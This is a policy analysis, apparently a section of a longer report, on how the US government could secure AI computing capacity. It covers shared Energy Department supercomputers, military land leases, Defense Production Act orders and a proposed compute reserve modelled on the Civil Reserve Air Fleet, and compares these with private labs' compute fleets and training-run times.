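One objection is that the department seems to have chosen its partners without an open competition. It stressed that Discovery came from a competitive process, but described Lux only as a "new commonsense approach to computing partnerships". If Oak Ridge had invited offers, Nvidia might have offered more chips, or Google might have accepted a smaller share of the computing time. The chosen companies also gain an advantage over rivals, because scientists who learn to use AMD's software on Lux may later ask their employers for AMD's chips.

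The department's main answer to this objection is speed, since a full competition for a machine like Discovery can take a year or more. But it could have held a much shorter one for Lux. Giving AMD, Nvidia and other companies two months to make offers would have taken far less time than the machine's later delays. The department can also point out that it did not favor a single chipmaker, since it chose AMD for Oak Ridge and Nvidia for Argonne. Using both keeps the laboratories from depending on one supplier, but it does not show that either deal was the best available.

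Another objection is that companies may use public sites for their own priorities. On Lux, half the computing time goes to paying users, and AMD helps decide who some of them are. An oil company's private search for new deposits could run in a public building while a university team waits for time. The department responds that shared machines are for "mutual benefit" and also advance the technology that science depends on. This answer is reasonable if the paying users' money made the machine possible, because the university team would otherwise have had no share of Lux, but it is weaker if the government paid for most of the hardware.

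Argonne says researchers will train models on Equinox and Solstice with Nvidia's Megatron-Core software and run them with its TensorRT, which works only on Nvidia's chips. Despite the rule that Genesis work be "architecture-agnostic," a team that builds everything around TensorRT would have to rewrite part of its program before moving to Lux. In an emergency, that could keep the team from using whichever machine was free.

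### Taking over a whole machine

The shared model would be more useful in a crisis if the government could temporarily take the companies' half. None of the public descriptions of Lux, Equinox or Solstice mentions such a right. Operators at Oak Ridge could stop the paying users' jobs within minutes, but the laboratory might then owe those users refunds or damages. Without such a right, the department would need the users' consent or a priority order.

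A clause written in advance would be simpler. It might give paying users 48 hours to save their work, make up their lost computing hours after the emergency, and limit each takeover to 60 days. Some customers would demand a lower price in exchange, since a takeover could make a company training a model miss a product deadline. Others, such as a university with no fixed deadline, might accept the risk for a small discount.

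The takeover clause would be much more useful at Argonne than at Oak Ridge. If all the chips were equally fast, Genesis's half of Lux, at Oak Ridge, would need about five years for the 3 million chip-days of the drug search. Taking the paid half as well would reduce that to about two and a half years, which is still far too slow for an epidemic. Half of Solstice, at Argonne, would finish in 60 days, and the whole machine in 30. The clause would be easiest to negotiate there before Nvidia and Oracle have installed the chips.

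### Private data centers on Energy Department land

The department also offers companies land without asking to share a particular machine. In April 2025 it identified 16 possible sites for AI data centers, and in July it chose four to pursue first: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The land is attractive because some of it already has large power connections, and companies can build new power plants beside their data centers. The Army has a similar program for its bases.

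The same week, President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centers and make more federal land available for them. The department cited that order when it announced the Argonne deal, so the laboratory partnerships and the land leases have some of the same legal and political support. But the Oak Ridge partnership gives Genesis half of Lux, while an ordinary lease gives the government rent and lets the company own the chips, run the data center and choose its customers.

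The department promoted the four sites as a way to build data centers and power plants quickly. It did not announce a share of the compute for its laboratories, though individual leases could still include one. Building on federal land would not by itself give the laboratories a share, because the servers belong to the tenant.

The Department of Energy has a good opportunity to ask for compute before it signs a lease, while the company still needs the site. Suppose a company wants to put 100,000 chips on the Savannah River Site. The department could lower the rent in return for 5% of the machine time, or for the right to use more in an emergency. Five percent would equal 5,000 chips running all year, three times what Genesis gets from Lux, and the department would not have to buy or operate any of them. The company would probably resist if it had already promised all its capacity to a frontier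 lab. It might agree more readily if the government accepted off-peak hours.

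## The case for reserving or owning government capacity

The government can secure computing power in advance in several ways, such as asking a tenant for emergency machine time before signing a lease. Supporters argue that the government could not easily buy enough during a crisis. Data centers take years to build, other customers have already claimed the best chips, and few commercial buildings are approved for secret data.

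### The argument for buying early

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thinks a wartime shortage of compute would be "catastrophic" (Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). The best public evidence on wartime demand comes from Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), a think tank on technology and national security, reports that daily use of AI on the Maven targeting system rose by 4,425% during the first 38 days. Use peaked at 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day.

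These figures show how fast demand can grow, but the amount of hardware used was probably modest. If one chip processes 1,000 tokens a second, 20 billion tokens a day would require about 230 chips. Another increase by the same factor would require more than 10,000. SCSP argues that a war with China would need far more compute than the Pentagon now plans to have.

Retraining models could require more chips than running them. In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), Maj. Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University, argues that armies will have to update their AI systems as a war changes. For example, if an enemy starts disguising its trucks, a model that finds trucks in satellite images may need retraining. Carroll thinks quick access to commercial chips could cut retraining time from weeks to days.

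The administration broadly agrees, but neither its July 2025 AI Action Plan nor its June 2026 national security memorandum reserves any chips by itself. The plan sets a goal to "codify priority access to computing resources", and MeriTalk describes it as urging the Pentagon to make formal agreements with cloud companies. Defense One (2025) reports that the plan grants the Pentagon priority access to commercial clouds in a crisis, but the passage it quotes only sets the goal. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 90 days to write a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough compute, including new high-security facilities if Congress funds them.

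### Four ways to secure capacity

The government can prepare computing capacity before an emergency in three ways, or it can use emergency law once the emergency begins. These options differ mainly in who pays beforehand and how long the government must then wait for capacity.

| Form | Who pays while it stands idle | How soon the government can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A data center built for government customers | The owner, either a company or the taxpayer | Years to build, then at once for approved users |
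| A fixed block of chips under contract | The government | At once |
| A standby right to commercial chips | Nobody, because the company keeps using them; the government pays a fee or offers other business | Days, or longer for secret work |
| A priority-rated order under the Defense Production Act | Nobody, because the government holds nothing in advance | Days to months, depending on what it orders |

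Reserving a fixed block of chips is simple but expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping 30,000 chips under contract all year in case of an epidemic would cost about $526 million, compared with $144 million for the drug search itself. The government could recover some of that value by running fusion simulations on the chips until an emergency begins.

AI companies already buy blocks of computing capacity from each other. Google agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month until mid-2029, and Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to InternetUA's *Пентагон планує купити у SpaceX потужності для ШІ на кілька мільярдів доларів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Google's monthly payment is more than four times the ceiling on each of the Defense Department's 2025 prototype agreements.

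A standby right could be much cheaper. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar promise to hand over 30,000 chips on three days' notice, and the government pays them 5% of the normal rent in return, about $26 million a year. If the government also pays double rent during emergencies, and has one 100-day emergency every ten years, its average cost is about $55 million a year, roughly a tenth of the cost of the block. The 5% is invented, and companies that are short of chips might demand several times as much.

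A forward market could make fixed blocks of compute easier to buy. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommends developing spot and forward markets for compute, like those for commodities. In a forward market, a buyer could agree on a price today for the use of 30,000 chips next March. This would suit a laboratory planning a large simulation, but it would be less useful for responding to an epidemic, because nobody can know in advance when the chips will be needed.

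### How a priority-rated order would work

Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company that receives a priority-rated order passes the priority on to the suppliers it needs to fill the order. An order to a frontier lab could therefore bind the cloud company that rents chips to the lab. The Defense Production Act generally protects companies from damages if they break other contracts to fill a rated order, so the customers whose contracts are broken bear much of the loss.

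The government can most easily claim priority over goods that a factory is about to ship. If Nvidia has 50,000 chips ready for several buyers, an official can direct the first 10,000 to a national laboratory without interrupting anyone's work, although the laboratory still has to install them. Taking over chips in a running data center can be faster, but the operator has to stop other customers' jobs, erase or isolate their data, and load the government's software. The government also cannot make an ordinary building suitable for secret work overnight by issuing an order.

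The Act's expiry date is another uncertainty. A contract signed in peacetime would give the government something to rely on if the priority power lapsed. It would also let the two sides settle the price, the notice period and the security rules before an emergency.

### Signed deals and hoped-for customers

Several companies have announced large amounts of computing capacity for the government, but few of these plans have a customer that has promised to pay. The table gives each plan's latest reported status.

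| Plan | What is firm | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| HPE cloud for Defense Department data centers | A ten-year award valued at $931 million | A public number of AI chips |
| Army leases at Fort Bliss and Dugway | Two chosen developers and a reported lease at Fort Bliss | A public amount of compute for the Army |
| Amazon's government data centers | Amazon's plan to spend up to $50 billion | Announced sites, a full timetable and committed customers |
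| CoreWeave and Leidos classified cloud | An announced collaboration | Definitive agreements and federal money |
| SpaceX capacity for the Pentagon | Reported talks | A contract |
| The Pentagon's AI Arsenal | A $29.5 billion budget request | Approval by Congress |

Amazon announced the largest of the company plans in November 2025. The plan would add 1.3 gigawatts of data center capacity for federal agencies, with construction starting in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025). Deseret News reported that the capacity would serve Amazon's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, and that Amazon had not disclosed the sites, the power source or the spending timeline.

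Amazon will sell this capacity as a cloud service, so it pays for any machines that agencies do not rent. This is good for taxpayers while demand is uncertain. But Amazon can build less than $50 billion worth if demand falls short, and an agency that has not reserved a share may find in an emergency that other agencies are using the machines. Deseret News also warned about relying on one provider, citing an Amazon outage in October 2025 that disrupted some government services.

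CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced a smaller plan in July 2026. CoreWeave would put its AI cloud in buildings approved for secret intelligence work, and Leidos would handle the approvals and security. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) reported that the companies had not signed definitive agreements and deployment would depend on the government's missions and budgets. CoreWeave had more than a gigawatt of power in use, but could offer the government only what would fit in approved buildings.

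The SpaceX deal was even less certain, as the talks could still have fallen apart. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was discussing data center capacity worth billions of dollars with the Pentagon. Reuters' *Musk's SpaceX in talks to provide computing power to the Pentagon* (2026) relayed that report but could not verify it. eWeek's *SpaceX Could Challenge AWS, Microsoft and Google in Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) noted that the Pentagon already buys cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, so SpaceX would have to compete with them on price and security.

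The clearest signed commitment, and one of the smallest, is a ten-year production agreement that HPE (2025) announced in November 2025 to build a private cloud in the department's own data centers. It follows a prototype that began in 2024. The agreement is worth $931 million in total, about what Google pays SpaceX in a month. The cloud will support AI among many other services, and HPE did not describe it as an emergency reserve.

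The Pentagon also wants to own far more hardware. Under its AI Arsenal plan, it would build several hardened data centers and fill them with government-owned chips, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. At least some of the money would have to come from a separate budget bill. The department's fiscal 2027 request assumes $350 billion from that bill, the Congressional Research Service notes. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in June that without it the Pentagon would "not be able to buy as much or move as fast", MeriTalk reported.

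### The Army's land leases

The Army is using land instead of cash to get data centers built. Section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the military lease out property it wants to keep but is not fully using. In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would get about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay to build, run and eventually remove the data centers. The Army expected the Texas site to begin operating in fiscal 2027 and the Utah site in fiscal 2029.

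The Army called the choice "not yet final" in March. By December 7, Carlyle had leased the Fort Bliss land, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*. The article described two of the military's data center projects as real deals and most of the others as proposals.

It is unclear how much computing power the Army will receive. *以土地换算力* ("Land for Computing Power"), a Chinese article by 李 that draws on a Financial Times report, put each project at about $2 billion and said the Army would get compute in return for its land. In its announcement, the Army promised to improve "computational capability for the warfighter" but gave no amount. Its share could be anything from a few racks of servers to a large part of the site.

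The next round of leases seems to be more about electricity. In November the Army offered 25-year leases on land at nine more bases, with proposals due by January 18, 2027. It preferred data centers with power plants and would consider power plants alone, but not data centers alone (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). The Army wants reliable energy in return for the land, according to Federal News Network's *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (2026).

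An Air Force program gives tenants even more freedom. It offered more than 3,100 acres at five bases, with leases of up to 50 years for defense or other projects, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*. A tenant could do only commercial work for the entire lease.

### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

Supporters of standby contracts often point to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines promise aircraft to the military in an emergency. The government created it in 1952 because it wanted a more orderly way to obtain aircraft than commandeering them, as it had for the Berlin Airlift, according to Wikipedia's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The fleet had 450 aircraft in 2022.

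An airline joins the reserve fleet by signing a contract that pledges particular aircraft. According to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, the airline must already have flown comparable commercial services for a year, and military pilots and mechanics inspect its planes, training and maintenance. If the military activates the fleet, the airline must have the aircraft and crews ready within 24 to 72 hours. Its own crews fly the planes under civilian rules, and it can refuse a mission it considers too risky.

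The airlines get peacetime business in return. The military moves troops and cargo every week, and it gives preference to airlines in the fleet when it charters flights. An airline that pledges more capacity can earn a larger share of this work. The flights also give crews practice with military bases and procedures before a crisis.

The military first asks for volunteers. If it still needs more planes, the head of U.S. Transportation Command can activate one of three stages with the defense secretary's approval. Stage I is for small regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war in one region, and Stage III for national mobilization. Within each stage, the military calls up only the aircraft it needs.

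The military has activated the fleet only three times. The first was in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the military moved to Stage II in January 1991 as the Gulf War began. It used Stage I in February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, and again in August 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan. The 2021 activation called for 18 aircraft from six airlines, according to Federal Times' *US has planes, boats on call for emergencies. Why not satellites* (2023). These aircraft carried evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan, while military crews flew the dangerous flights out of Kabul.

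So the fleet costs little between wars and still has plenty of members. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the program has more than the required minimum, which is the equivalent of 256 wide-body aircraft. Rare activation helps attract airlines, which can accept steady business in exchange for an interruption that may come once in a generation.

### Calling up chips that are already busy

AI chips are harder to spare than aircraft. American AI companies "can't get enough of them", according to the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026). Airlines also keep their planes busy, but when United cancels a flight, many of its passengers can find seats with Delta. If Ash, Birch and Cedar are all full, a business that loses its chips at Ash has no other provider to turn to.

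A standby right can still be useful when all of a company's chips are in use, because some AI work is easy to interrupt. A company can pause an experiment, save its progress and resume later, but customers notice at once when a chatbot stops. If each of the three companies gave the government 10,000 of its 45,000 experiment chips for 100 days, each would lose 22% of its experimental capacity during that time, and perhaps 22 days of research progress.

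A lab racing its competitors would dislike losing three weeks, but it would lose less ground if all its domestic competitors lost the same amount of time. If the reserve is voluntary and only Ash and Birch join, Cedar can continue its research and catch up with them during the emergency. The government would need to sign up all the large companies or pay the members enough to accept that risk.

Peacetime business is also a weaker incentive for AI companies, given how little the Defense Department initially committed to each frontier lab. The government could offer other things the companies want. The Institute for Progress's *Special Compute Zones* proposes trading help with permits, power and financing for better security at data centers. The same trade could include a standby right.

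Computing also differs from air transport in its security needs, because a soldier can board an ordinary airliner but an analyst cannot upload secret files to an ordinary cloud. Commercial data centers may employ foreign nationals, and they run other customers' programs alongside the government's. Carroll proposes software that controls access and leaves no secret data behind. She acknowledges that such controls "are not foolproof" but thinks the speed could justify the risk in a crisis. The drug search would avoid most of this problem, because much of its data would not be secret.

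Airlines in the reserve fleet can refuse a risky mission, but under the June 2026 memorandum, agencies must make sure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use. A compute reserve could let companies refuse before they hand over the chips, but not afterward. Companies that object to some military uses might still decline to join.

### Proposals for a compute reserve

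The idea of a compute reserve predates the current shortage of AI chips. After the COVID-19 consortium of 2020, federal officials drew up the *National Strategic Computing Reserve*, a blueprint for mobilizing computers from government, universities and companies in a crisis. It compared the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the Merchant Marine, according to OODA Loop's *Inspired by COVID-19 HPC Consortium, Cabinet-level National Science and Technology Council's Blueprint*. The main improvement over the consortium would have been having agreements and staff in place before the next emergency.

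SCSP proposed a more military version in August 2026. Under its Strategic Compute Reserve, the government would agree terms with commercial data centers and approve them for classified work in peacetime, so that they could switch to it in a war. This would avoid rushed approvals, but companies would have to meet expensive security rules every day for an emergency that might never happen, and the government would probably have to pay for the security measures.

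Carroll wants similar contracts but would rely more on software than on separate buildings. She opposes filling classified data centers with spare chips, because the chips would sit idle between crises and the government would compete with companies for already scarce hardware. The Space Force has tried to apply the same model to satellites. Davenport argues in *US Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve* that applying lessons from the air fleet would make companies more willing to join.

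The air fleet's history also suggests a compromise between owning and reserving. The military owns large transport planes for regular needs and dangerous flights, and uses the airlines when it runs short. It could also own enough chips for everyday classified work and keep standby rights to many more. The AI Arsenal could supply the owned part, although $29.5 billion seems like a lot for a system that used 20 billion tokens a day at its wartime peak. The case for spending that much depends on using the chips to train models, or on demand growing many times over.

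### A public AI workforce

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, argues that the government should build its own AI models as well as own its computers. It calls for publicly owned cloud computing, data and model development, along with rules to keep private AI companies from abusing their market power.

The Vanderbilt paper's main security argument is that the government needs independence from contractors, because a contractor might withhold a vital service if its leaders disagree with the government. The paper gives Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network in Ukraine as an example. Public engineers could also judge whether a company's product was worth its price, and companies might charge less if the government had an alternative. The paper adds that if a model has dangerous abilities,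 accountable public employees should be the first to find them.

Lockwood, who answered the paper point by point, considers much of this unrealistic. The paper predicts that a public program would attract "a more affordable mission-driven staff", but he replies that skilled AI researchers are not affordable by government standards and will leave for companies that pay more. Keeping them would take competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. He also thinks building a parallel system for training frontier models would be far too expensive, and he cites the Energy Department's long record of buying supercomputers from companies as a better approach.

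Salaries may be less of an obstacle than Lockwood suggests. A team of 500 people earning $1 million each would cost $500 million a year, less than 2% of the AI Arsenal request. But each would earn more than twice as much as the president, which would be hard to defend in Congress. Contractors run most of the national laboratories and have more freedom over pay than ordinary agencies do. The June memorandum also directs agencies to use special hiring and pay rules, and calls for a reserve of outside AI experts.

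Lockwood's objection about the cost of training is stronger. Most research compute goes to experiments, so a public lab would have to pay for experiments to learn what works before it could complete a successful training run. Often, these would repeat experiments that private companies have already done. The lab would also need new chips every few years to keep up.

Lockwood also asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product from the government over politics. The Defense Department's 2026 break with Anthropic is a partial example, since the company refused to drop its limits on military use, although the department ended the relationship. The government could protect itself against losing a supplier more cheaply than by building a public frontier lab. It could download an open-weight model, which anyone may copy, and run it on its own machines. A few dozen engineers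 could maintain the model and retrain it for satellite images, and no company could switch it off. It would probably be less capable than the best commercial models, but the department could use it while installing a replacement for the lost supplier's model.

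## How much computing power these arrangements command, and how soon

By early December 2026, Lux was the only one of the new shared supercomputers known to be open, and the government's half has about 2,000 chips. A year earlier, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million older chips. The planned arrangements are much larger, and two could rival today's biggest private data centers if Congress and the companies carried them out in full.

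### Counting different chips in one unit

Counting chips can mislead because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) instead uses H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the number an Nvidia H100 can do. Each of the Nvidia Blackwell chips planned for Equinox and Solstice is worth about 2.5 H100s, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Solstice's 100,000 chips would therefore equal about 250,000 H100s.

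Nvidia announced 200 megawatts of power for Solstice, which is consistent with 100,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows about 2,090 watts for each Blackwell chip and its share of the surrounding equipment, or 209 megawatts for 100,000 chips.

The Energy Department gave no cost for Solstice. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee cost about $35.8 billion for the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s, or about $32,000 per H100 equivalent. At that rate, Solstice would cost about $8 billion, more than all the federal commitments the White House announced for Genesis in July. Most of the money would presumably have to come from Nvidia, Oracle or their customers.

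The table applies these ratios to the other arrangements and converts money for renting compute into chips at $2 per chip-hour. "About" marks an estimate.

| Arrangement | H100-equivalents | Megawatts | Money | Available | What the government can direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 2025 defense agreements | None reserved; the full ceilings would rent about 23,000 for two years | None | $800 million ceiling; $8 million committed at first | Since mid-2025 | Its own requests, but no chips |
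| Genesis tools and credits | None reserved; about 27,000 for five years at most | None | $2.4 billion | Over several years | Research teams' use, within each donor's terms |
| Lux | About 10,000 | About 8 | Part of a $1 billion deal | November 2026 | Half |
| Equinox | About 25,000 | About 20 | Not public | Due in the first half of 2026; apparently late | Not public |
| Solstice | About 250,000 | 200 | Not public; about $8 billion at Colossus 2's rate | No date | Not public |
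| HPE's defense cloud | Not public | Not public | $931 million over ten years | In stages | All |
| Army leases in Texas and Utah | Not public | Not public | About $2 billion each, from the developers | Fiscal 2027 and 2029 | Not public |
| Amazon's government data centers | About 1 million if fully built | 1,300 | Up to $50 billion | No full timetable | Whatever agencies rent |
| AI Arsenal | About 900,000 at most | Not public | $29.5 billion requested | No date; needs Congress | All |
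| Priority order | In principle, any American company's chips | No fixed amount | Nothing in advance | Days to months, if the law is in force | What the order covers |

The two largest estimates are rough. Amazon may fill its buildings with its own Trainium chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's, and the 1,300 megawatts may include cooling. The Pentagon would have to spend part of the AI Arsenal money on hardened buildings, so it would get fewer than 900,000.

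Few of these plans combine scale with government control. The AI Arsenal would, but Congress has not paid for it.

### The private fleets

Epoch AI's figures for the leading labs are from the end of 2025, and those for single data centers are from the second half of 2026.

| Lab or data center | H100-equivalents | Megawatts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1,900 | December 2025 |
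| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Not public | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | About 1,400 | December 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Not public | December 2025 |
| SpaceX's AI lab | 0.62 million | Not public | December 2025 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.11 million | 946 | August 2026 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Less than Colossus 2 | 1,037 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Less than Colossus 2 | 824 | November 2026 |

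The rows overlap because Anthropic uses both Colossus 2 and New Carlisle. The estimates for the labs are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips. The power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. New Carlisle draws more power than Colossus 2 but does less computing, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips are less efficient than Blackwells.

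Even with these uncertainties, private companies clearly have far more computing power than the public projects. Together the five labs had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, more than 600 times as much as all of Lux. A finished Solstice would have less than a quarter of Colossus 2's computing power and about a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Private companies also add capacity much faster than any public plan would. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped Google's AI chips with the combined power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, the equivalent of one Solstice every 12 days.

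### Capital spending, credits and ceilings

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is roughly $740 billion, or $2 billion a day. The Genesis commitments of $2.4 billion are about 0.3% of that amount, and the four defense contract ceilings, which total $800 million over two years, are about 0.1%.

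These percentages give a fair sense of scale, but the three kinds of money buy different things. Capital spending pays for land, buildings, power equipment and chips. Some of it is unrelated to AI, such as spending on Amazon's warehouses, and some of this year's total is for data centers that will open later. A company that spends $32,000 on capacity equal to one H100 can use it until it wears out or becomes obsolete, while a laboratory with $32,000 in credits, at $2 an hour, can use the same capacity for only 22 months. The department may never spend most of the $800 million under its ceilings.

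The labs' own computing bills are a better comparison because they are also mostly rent. Epoch AI put Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company would spend as much as the combined ceilings of all four defense agreements in about a week, and as much as the whole Genesis commitment in a little over three weeks. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

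Buying compute also takes longer than one would expect from these figures. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explained that labs often have to order capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and in April Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. A government that suddenly had $10 billion to spend would have to wait for capacity along with the labs.

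### One training run on Solstice

A few weeks of Solstice would nevertheless be enough to train a very capable model. A Blackwell chip can do between 2.25 and 2.5 petaFLOP a second, depending on the version, in the 16-bit arithmetic that labs commonly use for training. At the lower figure, 100,000 chips can do at most 2.25 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If a training run gets 40% of that, the machine does 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 13 days. At 30%, it takes 17 days.

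In December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less. The total includes training after a model's first pass through its data, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that some of these models advanced the frontier. In it, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute.

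If the government had all of Solstice for two weeks, along with Anthropic's methods, data and staff, it could train a model like most of the Claude models of 2026. Even Lux would be useful on the same terms. Its Genesis half could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about two months, and Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers start at that size.

"Most" allows for larger models, however. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov considered a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, and guessed that its successor would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. The first run would occupy Solstice for 39 days and the second for more than six months.

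### Advertised exaflops

Argonne's Solstice and Equinox machines will not be a thousand times faster than China's LineShine at the same work, although Nvidia's figure for them is about a thousand times LineShine's score. Nvidia promised 2,200 exaflops from the two machines together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*. One exaflops is 10¹⁸ operations a second. LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer in the June 2026 ranking, scored just under 2.2 exaflops, according to Morgan (2026) in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*.

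The ranking is based on the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations. Nvidia's figure is based on 4-bit numbers, which can have only 16 values. That is precise enough for running many finished models but too coarse for most training.

Divided among 110,000 chips, 2,200 exaflops comes to 20 petaflops each. That rate assumes the chip can skip half of its multiplications because they involve zeros. Without this shortcut, it falls to 10. Using 8-bit numbers halves it to 5, and 16-bit numbers halve it again to 2.5. At 40% of that maximum, each chip delivers 1 petaflops of useful training, a twentieth of the advertised rate. The two machines would therefore need about ten and a half days to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run, compared with 13 hours at the full 2,200 exaflops. A lab that trains partly with 8-bit numbers, as some do, could finish somewhat sooner.

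The Department of Energy similarly claims in its Genesis slides that its supercomputers provide more than 4 zettaflops, or 4,000 exaflops, at low precision. The slides do not list the machines, and the total probably includes some that are unfinished, since Solstice and Equinox alone would supply more than half of it. If the department counted the way Nvidia did, the total is equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, less than half the computing power of Colossus 2. The slides put the machines' power use, which is easier to compare, at about 230 megawatts, a quarter of Colossus 2's supply.

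### What 13 days leaves out

The calculation assumes the first attempt succeeds. If a run fails halfway through and has to restart, it takes almost 20 days.

It also assumes that someone already knows what to run. OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research and development spending in 2024. If a new project had to do the rest of the research and development itself, a 10²⁶ FLOP model would require about 10²⁷ FLOP in all, and Solstice would need more than four months. If final runs took 23% of the total, as they did at MiniMax, Solstice would need eight weeks. These figures are rough because the shares measure a whole year's spending on several models.

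Better methods and data also reduce the compute needed for training, which FLOP counts don't show. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a team using 2019's methods and data would need about 44 times as much compute for the same result. At that ratio, Solstice's 13 days would become about a year and a half. Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the ratio at the frontier could be quite different, but a government that had the chips without a lab's data and methods would be at a large disadvantage.

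Running the finished model also takes computing power. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its AI researcher at 50 times human speed in September 2027. If a person thinks at about 10 tokens a second and an H100 produces 1,000, these copies would need 150,000 H100s. That is 60% of Solstice, and it would be occupied for as long as the copies kept running, whereas a training run ends.

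### Total research compute

Supporters of consolidation can accept all of this and still argue that Solstice is a poor substitute for a merger. They want a project that does research faster than any rival, which depends more on total research compute than on the ability to finish one training run.

Solstice, the government's largest planned shared machine, would roughly match the computing power that Anthropic used for research in 2025. Anthropic paid a reported $6.8 billion for cloud computing that year, and most of its compute spending went to research and training, according to Epoch AI. At $2 per chip-hour, half of the $6.8 billion buys enough H100 time for about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% of the chips' maximum, or 24 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The real number was probably lower, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Solstice could do about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it ran all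 year. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about sixfold since 2025.

Some research also requires many chips at once. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes training methods that barely help small models but help large ones a great deal. In its invented example, a new design improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab with only enough computing power for the small test might discard the idea. With all of Solstice, researchers could run more than twenty of the larger tests in a month, while the Genesis half of Lux would take two months to run one.

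Faster engineers cannot fully make up for a shortage of compute. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineering 1.6 times as fast at the labs but speed up overall progress by only 15% to 20%. Progress also depends on other things, including compute for experiments. Some people who want to slow AI down also focus on compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a lab's compute that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and the lab uses much of the rest to serve customers.

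The labs' rapidly growing computing bills are weaker evidence, since much of the increase comes from customers' use of their models. Anthropic's record suggests that a moderate difference in compute can matter little. At the end of 2025 it had about two thirds as much as OpenAI, yet in November 2026 the two companies' newest models held the top two places in Epoch AI's capabilities index. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He still calls compute an important foundation, and labs find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require compute.

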